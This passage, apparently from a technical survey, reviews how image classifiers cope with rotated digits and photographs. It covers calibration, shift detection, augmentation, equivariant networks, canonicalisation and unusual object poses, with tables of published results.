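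In a further test, Lin and colleagues also applied the penalty to copies of the digits rotated by 90° and 180°, without using their labels. The log-likelihood under rotation improved again, but training now included digits at 90° and 180°.

### Handing unsure digits to a person

Calibration matters less if a person can always check a fixed share of the digits, because the classifier then only has to rank them so that its mistakes tend to come last. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) tested this ranking for a small convolutional network on digits rotated by 30° to 45°, plotting accuracy as digits were added from most to least certain. The paper's method, which estimates uncertainty from a single trained network, ranked the digits about as well as an ensemble and clearly better than DDU, another single-network method.

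Accepting every digit above a fixed confidence threshold is more fragile than checking a fixed share of the least confident digits. Suppose an operator finds that upright digits above 90% confidence are almost always right and accepts them all unchecked. If a scanner starts feeding pages in at an angle, the plain network's confidence stays high and many wrong digits pass. Checking the least confident tenth would catch some of them, but at 75° four digits in five are wrong, so most errors would remain.

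### Ensembles on photographs, and whether they are special

The ranking of methods on MNIST did not hold on photographs. Ovadia and colleagues tested CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE across these conditions and the 75th percentile, which reflects worse calibration.

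| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |

Ensembles did best overall, especially under the stronger distortions, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Variational inference was still fairly good on CIFAR-10, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. They warn that the methods' ranking on MNIST does not reflect their ranking on other datasets. A method that does best on rotated digits therefore needs a separate test before use on photographs.

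In a 2020 summary of the work, two of its authors, Snoek and Nado, wrote that temperature scaling often made calibration worse on shifted data. The figures for photographs don't support this if they meant worse than plain softmax, since temperature scaling has the lower ECE in all four columns. But it did worse than plain softmax on shifted advertising-click data.

Ensembles may do well because their members disagree, or merely because they are better classifiers. Ovadia and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by doubling the number of filters in single networks. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and large shifts.

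Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They used 137 single CIFAR-10 models and 78 single ImageNet models, and trained further networks to build ensembles. A single model's accuracy on ordinary test images closely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones. The ensembles followed the same trend, and they had no visible advantage in Brier score or log-likelihood on shifted images over single models with similar results on ordinary ones.

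In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the new one.

Abe and colleagues examined disagreement directly. If $U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ measures the uncertainty of a prediction, an ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

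$$U(\text{ensemble}) = \text{average } U \text{ of the members} + \text{disagreement}.$$

If one network is certain that an image is a 4 and another is certain that it is a 9, each has $U = 0$, but the average of their predictions has $U = 0.5$, all of it from disagreement. The members disagreed more on shifted images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same whether or not the images were shifted. Disagreement therefore added little to the members' own uncertainty as a way to detect a shift.

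The two results are compatible if doubling the filters didn't make Ovadia and colleagues' networks as accurate as the ensemble on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues reject the idea that ensembles give special protection against shift, but they still recommend them as a reliable way to improve a classifier, since training a single equally good network can be difficult.

They did not test rotated digits, and their rule would be hard to apply there. The plain ResNet-18 and the ensemble both have an error that rounds to zero at 0°, so there is almost no difference between them from which to predict one at 60°. VOGN reverses the pattern, with the worst Brier score of the three at 0° and the best at 60°. The dispute also matters less here because the ensemble's advantage is small. At 75° its average confidence is still about 80%, while its accuracy is 22%.

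### Detecting rotation without labels

Someone running a classifier usually has no labels for new images, so they cannot compute its accuracy, Brier score or ECE. They can instead measure whether the images have changed, but a detector that flags any change would also flag harmless ones, such as digits shifted by a few pixels.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, designed a score that should respond mainly to changes that affect the classifier. It combines two quantities. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen digit, and $p(x)$ the density of the training images, which is high for typical images and low for unusual ones. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much $f$ changes with each pixel. The gradient $\nabla \log p$ gives the direction in which the image would become more typical most quickly. The score is

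$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x),$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ over all the pixels.

This particular combination averages to zero over the training distribution. It equals $\frac{1}{p}\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla f)$, so multiplying by $p$ and integrating over all images gives the total flow of $p\,\nabla f$ out through a distant boundary, where $p$ is practically zero. If new images come from another distribution $q$, the average becomes

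$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\nabla f \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q}{p}\right].$$

The second gradient describes how the distribution has changed. Only the part of that change along $\nabla f$, the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, contributes to the average.

Kozyra and Reinert first tried this on two-dimensional points drawn from a standard normal distribution. The task was to predict $x_2 - x_1$. For a perfect predictor, $\nabla f = (-1, 1)$, $\nabla \log p = (-x_1, -x_2)$ and $\Delta f = 0$, so the score is $x_1 - x_2$. Moving all the points 10 units along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ leaves the average score at 0 and doesn't change the right answers. Moving them 10 units along $(1, -1)$ raises the average score to 14.1. A small trained network had its largest prediction errors in the same directions as its largest scores. A measure based only on $p$ was nearly the same in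 every direction.

For MNIST, they placed each digit in a 64×64 frame so that moving it would not cut anything off. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Train a convolutional classifier on the unrotated digits.
2. Train a second network to estimate $\nabla \log p$ by learning to remove noise from training images.
3. Compute the score for each test image, estimating $\Delta f$ from five random samples.
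4. Subtract the average score of held-out training images, because an imperfect estimate of $\nabla \log p$ can move the average away from zero.
5. Average the results over the whole test set.

Accuracy stayed level and the average score stayed near zero when the digits were shifted, but when they were rotated in steps of 18° up to 90°, the score rose with the angle as accuracy fell. Scores based only on how likely the images were did not distinguish shifts from rotations.

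The translation result is partly due to the choice of networks. The classifier averages its final feature maps over all positions, and the second network consists only of convolutions, so moving a digit on a blank background moves both gradients with it and barely changes their product. A harder test would use a classifier that does worse on translated digits, such as one with separate weights for each position, and check that the score then rises.

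The MNIST experiment also detects a change in a whole set of images, not in one digit. Kozyra and Reinert state that their guarantees for averages do not make the score reliable for single images. They tested single images on CIFAR-10-P, which applies mild movements, rotations and similar changes to photographs. They measured how often a changed image scores higher than an unchanged one, where 50% is chance. Their score reached 59.5%, and plain softmax confidence reached 59.8%.

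An operator could use the average score of each day's scans as an alarm, but the average doesn't estimate how many digits the classifier now gets wrong. It also depends on a good estimate of $\nabla \log p$, and Kozyra and Reinert offer no simple way to check in practice whether an estimate is good enough.

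## Remedies: rotated training data, built-in symmetry and realigning the image

An alarm can tell an operator that pages were scanned at an angle, but somebody still has to read them. Researchers have tried to make classifiers recognise rotated digits. Augmentation adds rotated digits to the training set, equivariant networks apply each filter in several orientations, and canonicalisation rotates an image back to its usual orientation before classification.

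### Training on rotated copies

To augment a training set, a program rotates each digit by a random angle before every pass through the data and keeps the label, so over many passes the network trains on the same digit at many angles. The network's design doesn't change, and classifying a digit takes no longer than before.

In *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks* (2022), a small convolutional network trained on 12,000 upright digits misclassified 67.9% of the mnist-rot test set. Rotation augmentation reduced the error to 6.12%. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, augmentation lowered accuracy on upright digits by 1 to 2 points.

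Augmentation raises accuracy only at the angles it covers. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) drew the training angles from a normal distribution centred on 45°, with a standard deviation of 20° in one dataset and 40° in another. In the first dataset, about 95% of the training digits lie between 5° and 85°. When they tested on the full circle, an ordinary network's accuracy dropped considerably at angles missing from training.

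Someone therefore has to choose the range. *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks* (2022) imposed different ranges of rotation on a small network and also let the network learn a range from the training digits, starting from five different values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Range imposed | Fully rotated digits | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 87.2 | 96.8 |
| 45° | 95.2 | 98.1 |
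| 90° | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| 135° | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| 175° | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Learned | 97.2 to 97.5 | 98.0 to 98.4 |

The 87.2% in the first row is far above what upright training achieves on rotated digits, so the training digits for that column must have been rotated too. The widest range is best for fully rotated digits but lowers accuracy on ordinary ones by about a point. Learning the range avoids this trade-off. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) also learned the range of augmentation from the training images, and reached 98.9% on rotated MNIST. But both methods need rotated training digits, because nothing in upright digits favors a wide range.

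### Each filter in four orientations

Cohen and Welling introduced group equivariant networks in 2016. Their four-rotation version changes an ordinary network as follows:

1. The first layer applies each filter at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which gives four feature maps per filter instead of one.
2. A filter in a later layer has separate weights for each of the four maps. The network applies this filter in four orientations too. With each quarter-turn it also moves the weights along by one map, because a stroke that was upright is now level.
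3. After the last convolution, the network averages each map over all positions and keeps the largest of the four values for each filter.

The earlier 3×3 filter gives 6 over an upright stroke. When the network also uses a copy of that filter turned by 90°, turning the stroke by 90° moves the 6 from one filter's map to the other's, and the largest value stays the same. Over a stroke at 45°, both filters give 0. The network takes the largest value only at the end because later filters depend on how the strokes lie relative to one another.

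The four orientations share weights, so they add computation but few or no weights. Edixhoven and colleagues compared a plain network with 20 filters per layer and a four-rotation network with 10. A 3×3 layer has 20 × 20 × 9 = 3,600 weights in the first network and 10 × 10 × 4 × 9 = 3,600 in the second. But the second network computes 40 output maps from 40 input maps, which takes 14,400 multiplications per position instead of 3,600.

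If a four-rotation network is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, its accuracy curve repeats every 90°. When trained on upright digits, it is as accurate at 90°, 180° and 270° as at 0°, and least accurate somewhere between these angles. If its accuracy at 0°, 15°, 30° and 45° matched that of Daxberger and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 (100%, 98%, 90% and 65%), its average over the full circle would be about 90%, roughly twice that of an ordinary network.

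Whether the network is exactly invariant can depend on a single pixel. Take an image five pixels wide and 2×2 pooling that moves two pixels at a time. The pooling covers the first four columns and leaves out the fifth. Turning the image brings a different edge into the fifth column, so the pooling leaves out different pixels. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that quarter-turns are exact if, in every layer,

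$$(i - k) \bmod s = 0,$$

where $i$ is the width of the layer's input, $k$ the width of the filter or pooling window and $s$ the number of pixels it moves at a time. They trained one small network to tell a picture from its own quarter-turned copy. With a picture 32 pixels wide it succeeded perfectly, and with one 33 pixels wide it could not do it at all.

They also trained digit networks on upright images 27, 28 and 29 pixels wide. Only the 28-pixel width satisfies the condition, and that network was much more accurate on rotated digits than the other two. All three did better than a plain network. When the training digits covered all angles, the width made no difference, and all three networks were about 96.9% accurate, compared with 91.6% for the plain network.

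By contrast, Mo and Zhao's four-rotation network scored only 44.81% over the full circle after upright training, against 44.53% for their ordinary network. An exactly invariant network should do far better. Edixhoven and colleagues believe that unsuitable pooling explains such low scores, and cite an earlier paper by Mo and Zhao as an example. But Mo and Zhao list an input width of 28 pixels, the width at which Edixhoven and colleagues' own network was exactly invariant, so the fault may lie elsewhere in the design or the code. The 44.81% is probably not typical of the method, since Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, also found that a four-rotation network handled most test angles well after upright training.

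### More than four orientations

Between quarter-turns, a filter's cells no longer line up with the pixels. A steerable filter avoids much of this problem because it is a weighted sum of fixed patterns whose rotation follows a formula. For example, if $G_x$ is a pattern that responds to changes in brightness from left to right and $G_y$ one that responds to changes from bottom to top, then

$$G_\theta = \cos\theta\, G_x + \sin\theta\, G_y$$

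responds to changes in the direction $\theta$. The network learns how much of each pattern to use and can calculate the filter at any orientation. Weiler and Cesa's E(2)-CNN, from 2019, is a general version of this design, and its software is still in use.

These networks usually apply a fixed number of orientations. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses eight and describes the network as exactly equivariant at multiples of 45° and approximately equivariant in between. *LieDetect* (2023) warns that equivariance may not be exact even at those eight angles, because filters sit on a square grid and four of the eight turns require interpolation. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016) found a practical sign of such errors. Its network, RotEqNet, is nominally unaffected by rotation, yet it did better when given several rotated copies of each test digit.

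Laptev, Savinov and colleagues (2016), in *TI-POOLING*, rotated the image and left the filters alone. Their network passes 24 copies of a digit, 15° apart, through the same convolutional layers. If $f_k$ is one of the features those layers compute, the network keeps its largest value over all the copies:

$$g_k(x) = \max_{\phi} f_k(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ runs over the 24 rotations. Turning the digit by 15° gives the same set of copies in a different order, apart from interpolation, so the largest value doesn't change. Each feature can take its largest value from a different copy. The network reached an error rate of 1.2% on mnist-rot, where the best earlier result that Laptev and colleagues knew of was 4.2%. It has to run its convolutional layers 24 times for every digit, although they argue that training is still faster than ordinary augmentation, which treats each copy as a separate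 example.

Mo and Zhao had the network sort the pixel values around each point before applying the filter. Turning a patch moves its values around the ring but leaves the sorted list almost unchanged. Sorting also discards information about shape. For example, a straight stroke and a right-angled bend both put ink in two of the eight outer cells of a 3×3 patch, so they look identical after sorting. Larger filters, which sort several rings separately, keep more of the shape. After training on upright digits, the network scored 88.98% on digits rotated through the full circle with 3×3 filters and 95.05% with 7×7 filters.

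### Rotated and upright training give different rankings

Mo and Zhao complain that some papers train networks with built-in symmetry on augmented data, which makes it hard to tell whether the design or the data produced the result. Any score on mnist-rot has the same problem because its training digits already appear at all angles. The table compares error rates after training on rotated digits with those after training on upright digits, both measured on digits at all angles. The figures for upright training come from several papers that used different amounts of training data, so small differences mean little.

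| Network | Rotated training, error (%) | Upright training, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 5.03 | 67.9 |
| Cohen and Welling's four-rotation network | 2.28 | 55.2 |
| Harmonic network | 1.69 | 7.6 |
| Network of differential invariants | 1.62 | 2.5 |
| RotEqNet | 1.09 | 20 to 27 |
| Oriented response network | 0.76 | 16 to 20 |
| E(2)-CNN | 0.68 | 5.6 |

The figures for rotated training come from *Steerable Transformers for Volumetric Data* (2024), *Rotation invariant CNN using scattering transform for image classification* (2021) and *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks*. The last paper gives 2.84% for the four-rotation network instead of 2.28%. The upright figures come from the last two papers and from Mo and Zhao.

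The ranking of the networks depends heavily on whether they were trained on rotated or upright digits. After rotated training, the oriented response network makes fewer than half as many errors as the network of differential invariants, which combines brightness gradients in ways that rotation doesn't affect. After upright training, it makes more than six times as many. A reader who saw only the scores from rotated training would therefore choose the wrong network for digits at unfamiliar angles. Karella and colleagues' network has the lowest error after upright training, about 1.5% at every rotated angle they list.

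E(2)-CNN, which also used augmentation, has the lowest error rate on mnist-rot in these lists, at 0.682%. *Steerable Transformers for Volumetric Data* (2024) still ranked it first and reported 0.97% for its own best network. On 50,000 test digits, 0.682% is 341 mistakes, with a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points, so two other networks in the 2022 list, at 0.709% and 0.714%, are too close to separate from it. *Orientation Convolutional Networks for Image Recognition* (2021) reports 0.55% on "MNIST-rot", but papers use that name for datasets of different sizes, so the figure is comparable only if the network was trained on the same 12,000 digits.

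Built-in symmetry also helps when the training digits already cover every angle. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2017) offer a reason in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*. They give an upper limit on the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data, and this limit grows with the square root of the variety of the inputs. If every digit has $T$ clearly different rotated versions, the full set of inputs is $T$ times as varied as the digits at one angle. An invariant classifier only has to learn the digits at one angle, which can lower the limit by a factor of up to $\sqrt{T}$, or 2 for four rotations and about 4.9 for 24. The result assumes that training and test digits come from the same distribution, so it does not cover angles missing from the training data.

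Built-in symmetry also did slightly better in a recent comparison. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, trained an equivariant network and an ordinary one on augmented data from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters. On rotated, scaled and sheared characters, the equivariant network scored 83.9% and the ordinary one 82.1%. On unchanged characters, they scored 84.1% and 83.2%.

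### Turning the image back

The other way to handle a rotated digit is to find its angle and undo the rotation. A spatial transformer, introduced in 2015, does this with a small extra network that predicts a transformation from the image. A second step resamples the image using that transformation and passes the result to the classifier. The extra network and the classifier train together on the classification labels, so the training data doesn't need angle labels.

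The extra network learns from the angles in its training data. Laptev and colleagues list error rates of 0.7% to 0.8% for spatial transformers and 1.2% for an ordinary convolutional network when the training and test digits were all within 90° of upright. Schmidt and Stober left out the 9s, trained on upright digits and tested on digits with random rotation, scaling and shear. The spatial transformer classified 49.8% of the test digits correctly, no better than the ordinary network's 50.2%.

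Schmidt and Stober replaced the learned estimate with a search that uses the trained classifier itself:

1. Rotate the test image to 17 equally spaced angles.
2. Compute $\log \sum_k e^{s_k}$ from the classifier's scores for each version. This number is high when at least one digit has a high score.
3. Keep the best few versions, with no more than one for each predicted digit, and repeat the process with different scalings and shears.
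4. Classify the best version that remains.

The raw number sometimes rises at a wrong angle, so they smooth it and look for a sharp peak instead of the highest value. With the same upright-trained classifier, the search raised average accuracy to between 88.9% and 89.8%, although the standard deviation over 25 random transformations was about 14 points. The method can work even though an ordinary network is highly confident on rotated digits, because the correct angle only has to stand out from the others. But it can fail when a wrong angle produces a convincing digit. Schmidt and Stober give the example of a rotated 5 that shares many features with a 9.

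Lindner and colleagues tested about twenty scores and nine search methods. Scores based on distance worked best, and the top one for MNIST was the average distance between the image's internal features and those of its nearest training images. With 60 evaluations per image, the method reached 89.8% accuracy on transformed digits without retraining. An ordinary classifier trained on augmented data reached 98.7%, and a canonicaliser with a specially trained score reached 98.1%.

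Running the search on every image also lowers accuracy on digits that were already upright. Accuracy on the original MNIST test set was 95.1% with the search and 99.2% for the classifier trained on augmented data. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a gate that skips the search when an image's score already looks normal. The gate restores most of the lost accuracy and saves time, but it also leaves some rotated images uncorrected. They set its threshold using held-out images with the same kinds of transformation as the test set.

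Large pretrained models can also identify which orientation looks right. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) used them this way on photographs rotated in steps of 45°, without training them for the task. In every setting that Mondal and colleagues had used in 2023, its method matched or beat the canonicalisers they had trained for those rotations.

### Whether augmentation produces real invariance

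A network trained on rotated digits may classify them all correctly without processing every orientation in the same way. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of such networks in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*. They trained five-layer networks without convolutions on 10,000 digits rotated by random quarter-turns, leaving out the 9s. One network had quarter-turn invariance built in, one was trained with augmentation alone, and one was trained with augmentation and a penalty for any change in its scores under rotation.

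They compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the answer. After rotating the maps back to the same orientation, they measured the maps' similarity on a scale where 1 means that the network relies on the same parts of the digit at every angle. They also measured how much the network's scores changed.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Change in scores | Similarity of saliency maps |
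|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Augmentation nearly matched the accuracy of built-in invariance, but the augmented network relied on different parts of the digit at each angle. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate features for each orientation. They report that its learned invariance weakens quickly when the inputs differ from the training data in other ways.

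The penalty made the network respond similarly at all angles but lowered its accuracy by six points. Moskalev and colleagues explain this with a single-layer linear network, $Wx$. If $gx$ is the rotated image, the penalty shrinks the weights' response to the difference $x - gx$ and never increases the response to anything else. Over many images, those differences include much of what distinguishes one digit from another.

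Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. They consider infinitely many networks with different random starting weights, each infinitely wide and trained on every image at each of a finite set of angles. The networks' average prediction is exactly equivariant throughout training for any input, including images unlike the training data.

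The proof uses the kernel formula behind Perin and Deny's theory, in which the prediction is $\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$. Turning two images together leaves their similarity unchanged, so for a rotation $g$,

$$\hat{y}(gx) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, gx) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(g^{-1}x_i, x).$$

With full augmentation, each $g^{-1}x_i$ is another training image with the same label and, by symmetry, the same coefficient. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the prediction doesn't change. Withholding one angle from one digit, as Perin and Deny did, breaks this argument because one of the terms is missing.

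*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of ordinary width that train on randomly chosen rotations. The proof assumes that rotation doesn't change the distribution of starting weights, which is usually true, and that the network's design meets a condition that many networks satisfy. The result still concerns the average over all possible starting weights. The paper calls its experiments with averages of actual networks supportive but not conclusive.

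The two sides mostly describe different things. Moskalev and colleagues studied single networks, while Gerken and Kessel studied ensembles and say that the individual members are not equivariant. A single classifier trained with augmentation can therefore still give different answers to an unusual digit and its rotated copy, while a large ensemble should mostly give the same answer to both.

However, predictions that agree can still be wrong. The theorem holds even before training, when the average prediction is useless because it is the same for every image. It also assumes that training covers all the angles in question, so it gives no reason to expect good accuracy at angles left out of the augmentation.

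### When orientation carries information

An invariant classifier cannot use orientation as a clue. When trained and tested on upright digits, Edixhoven and colleagues' exactly invariant network scored 97.7%, while the two inexact versions scored 98.4% and 98.5%. Mo and Zhao's sorted network scored 99.04%, compared with 99.43% for their ordinary one, and they attribute part of such losses to confusion between 6 and 9.

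Full rotation invariance can make a task impossible to learn if the label depends on orientation. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* built a dataset from pictures of two video-game characters, in which the label depends on both the character and whether it is roughly upright or upside down. A fully invariant steerable network gave the same answer for both orientations, so it could not learn the task. The paper's own method learned to ignore rotations of up to about 45° and still distinguished upright from upside-down pictures.

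For digits on forms, the most useful range of rotations is probably limited too. A page may be fed in slightly crooked, so the classifier should tolerate small rotations but still read a 6 as a 6. If pages can also arrive upside down, it is better to find the orientation of the whole page to tell 6s from 9s.

### What every remedy assumes

All these methods depend on someone knowing that the images will be rotated, so none of them prepares a classifier for other changes, such as those caused by a faded pen or a dirty scanner. With augmentation, the experimenter chooses rotation as the change to apply. In an equivariant network, the designer chooses the orientations of the filters. A canonicaliser searches only the transformations on its list, and Lindner and colleagues explicitly assume that the list includes whatever happened to the image.

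Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out rotated training copies on RotatedMNIST for this reason, which also applies to built-in symmetry. After training on upright digits, the best equivariant networks reach 94% to 98% accuracy at angles absent from the training images. But their designers knew the networks would be tested on rotation, so these scores measure how well the designers prepared for it and are little guide to how the networks would handle a change nobody expected.

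## Rotated and unusually posed objects in photographs

The designers of most photograph classifiers did not prepare them for a rotation test. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, ran one on standard networks, using all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. It gives an accuracy curve to set beside the one for digits:

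| Accuracy (%) | Upright | 10° | 25° | 45° | 90° | Flipped upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 76.6 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 59.9 | 46.5 | 46.9 |

Accuracy on photographs also falls as the angle increases, but much less than for digits. ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its upright accuracy at 45° and 65% at 90°. Daxberger and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on upright digits, kept 65% at 45° and only 21% at 75°. Colour and texture probably help with photographs because rotation preserves them, while a digit has little besides its shape. The training data probably helps too, because ImageNet's photographs don't show every object upright, so a hammer or a snake may already appear at many angles.

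The accuracy curve for photographs hardly recovers at 180°, probably because few photographed objects look the same after a half-turn, the way a 0 or an 8 does. The curve is also nearly symmetrical. ResNet-50's accuracy differs by less than half a point between left and right turns. Mirroring a photograph lowers this network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, and mirroring a photograph turned to the left gives the mirrored photograph turned to the right.

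### Random and worst-case angles

Average accuracy at each angle doesn't show whether the same images fail every time. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017; final version 2019) examined this for digits and photographs. The limits for both were rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

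For the random test, they changed each image once, by a random amount within that range. For the worst-case test, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. They also tested rotation alone.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
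| Random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst of 31 rotations | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Photographs have an advantage over digits at larger angles, but not within 30°. A random rotation in this range lowers accuracy by 4 points for the digit network, 8 for the ImageNet network and 17 for the CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet figure is uncertain, because Maheshwari's results for ResNet-50 imply an average loss of only about 4 points over the same range. The two experiments used different copies of the network and may have cropped the photographs differently.

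The gap between random and worst-case accuracy means that different images fail at different angles. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network misclassifies a photograph do not form one continuous range. A network can be right at 10°, wrong at 14° and right again at 20°. The smooth curve of accuracy against angle averages these irregular results over thousands of images.

Accuracy under random rotations and shifts is the better measure for photographs taken with a camera held slightly crooked. Worst-case accuracy matters if an attacker can choose the angle, and the attacker needs few attempts. Choosing the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image reduced accuracy to 20% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet. Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies raised worst-case accuracy to at least 96% on MNIST. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy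 by less than 3 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by about 10.

### Black corners and cropped edges

Unlike a digit on a blank background, a photograph fills its frame. Rotating a square photograph by 30° pushes about 15% of its area outside the frame and leaves four empty triangles with the same total area. At 45° the share is about 17%. Accuracy might therefore fall for reasons unrelated to orientation, either because part of the picture is missing or because the network was never trained on images with black triangles.

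To test the first possibility, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on photographs with a black margin wide enough that no rotation or shift pushed anything out of the frame. With the margin, accuracy on the worst rotation fell from 24.7% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.0% to 23.8% on ImageNet, so missing content can't be the main cause. But the margin doesn't remove unfamiliar edges, because the border between photograph and margin is level in training and slanted in the test.

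They also filled the empty areas of CIFAR-10 images with a reflection of the picture. This raised accuracy on random rotations and shifts from 60.8% to 66.4%, recovering about 6 of the 32 points lost. A network trained on transformed copies with black corners scored 91.1% on randomly transformed images with black corners and 87.7% on those with reflected corners. How the empty areas are filled therefore explains some of the loss in these tests, but apparently not most of it.

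Maheshwari's upside-down flip is a cleaner control because it only rearranges the pixels. It removes nothing, leaves no empty corners and needs no interpolation, but ResNet-50 still lost 25 points.

### Rotation in depth

All these rotations keep the same side of the object facing the camera. If a bus rolls onto its side or tips towards the camera, the picture shows its roof or underside and hides parts that were visible before. Rotating the original photograph cannot produce this view, because the photograph doesn't show those surfaces. Adding such views to the training data requires a 3D model of the object or more photographs of it.

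*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) used 3D models to test how image classifiers handle objects in unusual poses. Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 misclassified most of the poses tested. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) extended the method to 38 networks and a set of rendered images called ObjectPose.

ObjectPose has 17 objects, including an airliner, a tank and a park bench. Abbas and Deny turned each object around three axes, one at a time, in steps of 2°, and placed it in front of three backgrounds, which gives 27,540 images. They set aside the 1,683 images within 10° of upright for comparison, and used only objects that ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time in those positions. A network's failures on the other images therefore can't be explained only by the images being computer-generated.

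Every network's accuracy was lower on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and 29.5 on average. Accuracy was lowest at 90°, as it is for digits. Some errors are understandable, since a jeep seen from below could be almost any car, but even the best network made errors that are not, such as labeling a cannon at 90° as a harp.

Training set size made a large difference. Networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs did worst, and those trained on ImageNet-21k's 14 million did better. The best had trained on 300 million images (Noisy Student) or 3.6 billion (SWAG) before a final round of training on ImageNet. The choice between convolutional networks and transformers mattered little.

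The amount of training data does not fully explain the differences in loss. Two Noisy Student networks were trained on the same 300 million images. The one with 480 million weights had the smallest loss of all, but the one with 66 million did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images. SWAG had more weights than the larger Noisy Student network and was trained on twelve times as many photographs, but did not beat it. Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of images, while SWAG's included only crops and flips.

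The larger Noisy Student network was very robust when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole image. Its augmented training images included this kind of rotation but not rotation in depth, to which it was less robust. It also did somewhat worse when they rotated only the object in the image plane and kept the background upright. Weaker networks did better with the upright background, probably because they relied on it.

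Networks did worse on objects in unusual poses when the objects were also an unusual size. For most networks, accuracy on objects with both changes was close to the product of the accuracies on each change alone. For example, a network that gets 80% of unusual poses and 70% of unusual sizes right would get about 56% right when an object has both. A training set that includes many poses and many sizes may still contain few examples of a particular combination.

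Abbas and Deny also tested networks on photographs that people had taken while walking around everyday objects, and these were easier than the rendered images. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy. But someone walking around a chair rarely photographs it upside down or from underneath, so this test covers a narrower range of poses than the rendered images do.

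### People and vision-language models

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to look at an object and choose between two names for it, so guessing would score 50%. The test had 51 objects upright and 96 pictures of them in unusual poses. They tested five vision networks as well as vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. Most of the vision-language models came from 2024 and can answer questions in words, but SigLIP only scores how well a picture and a text match.

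| Accuracy (%) | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
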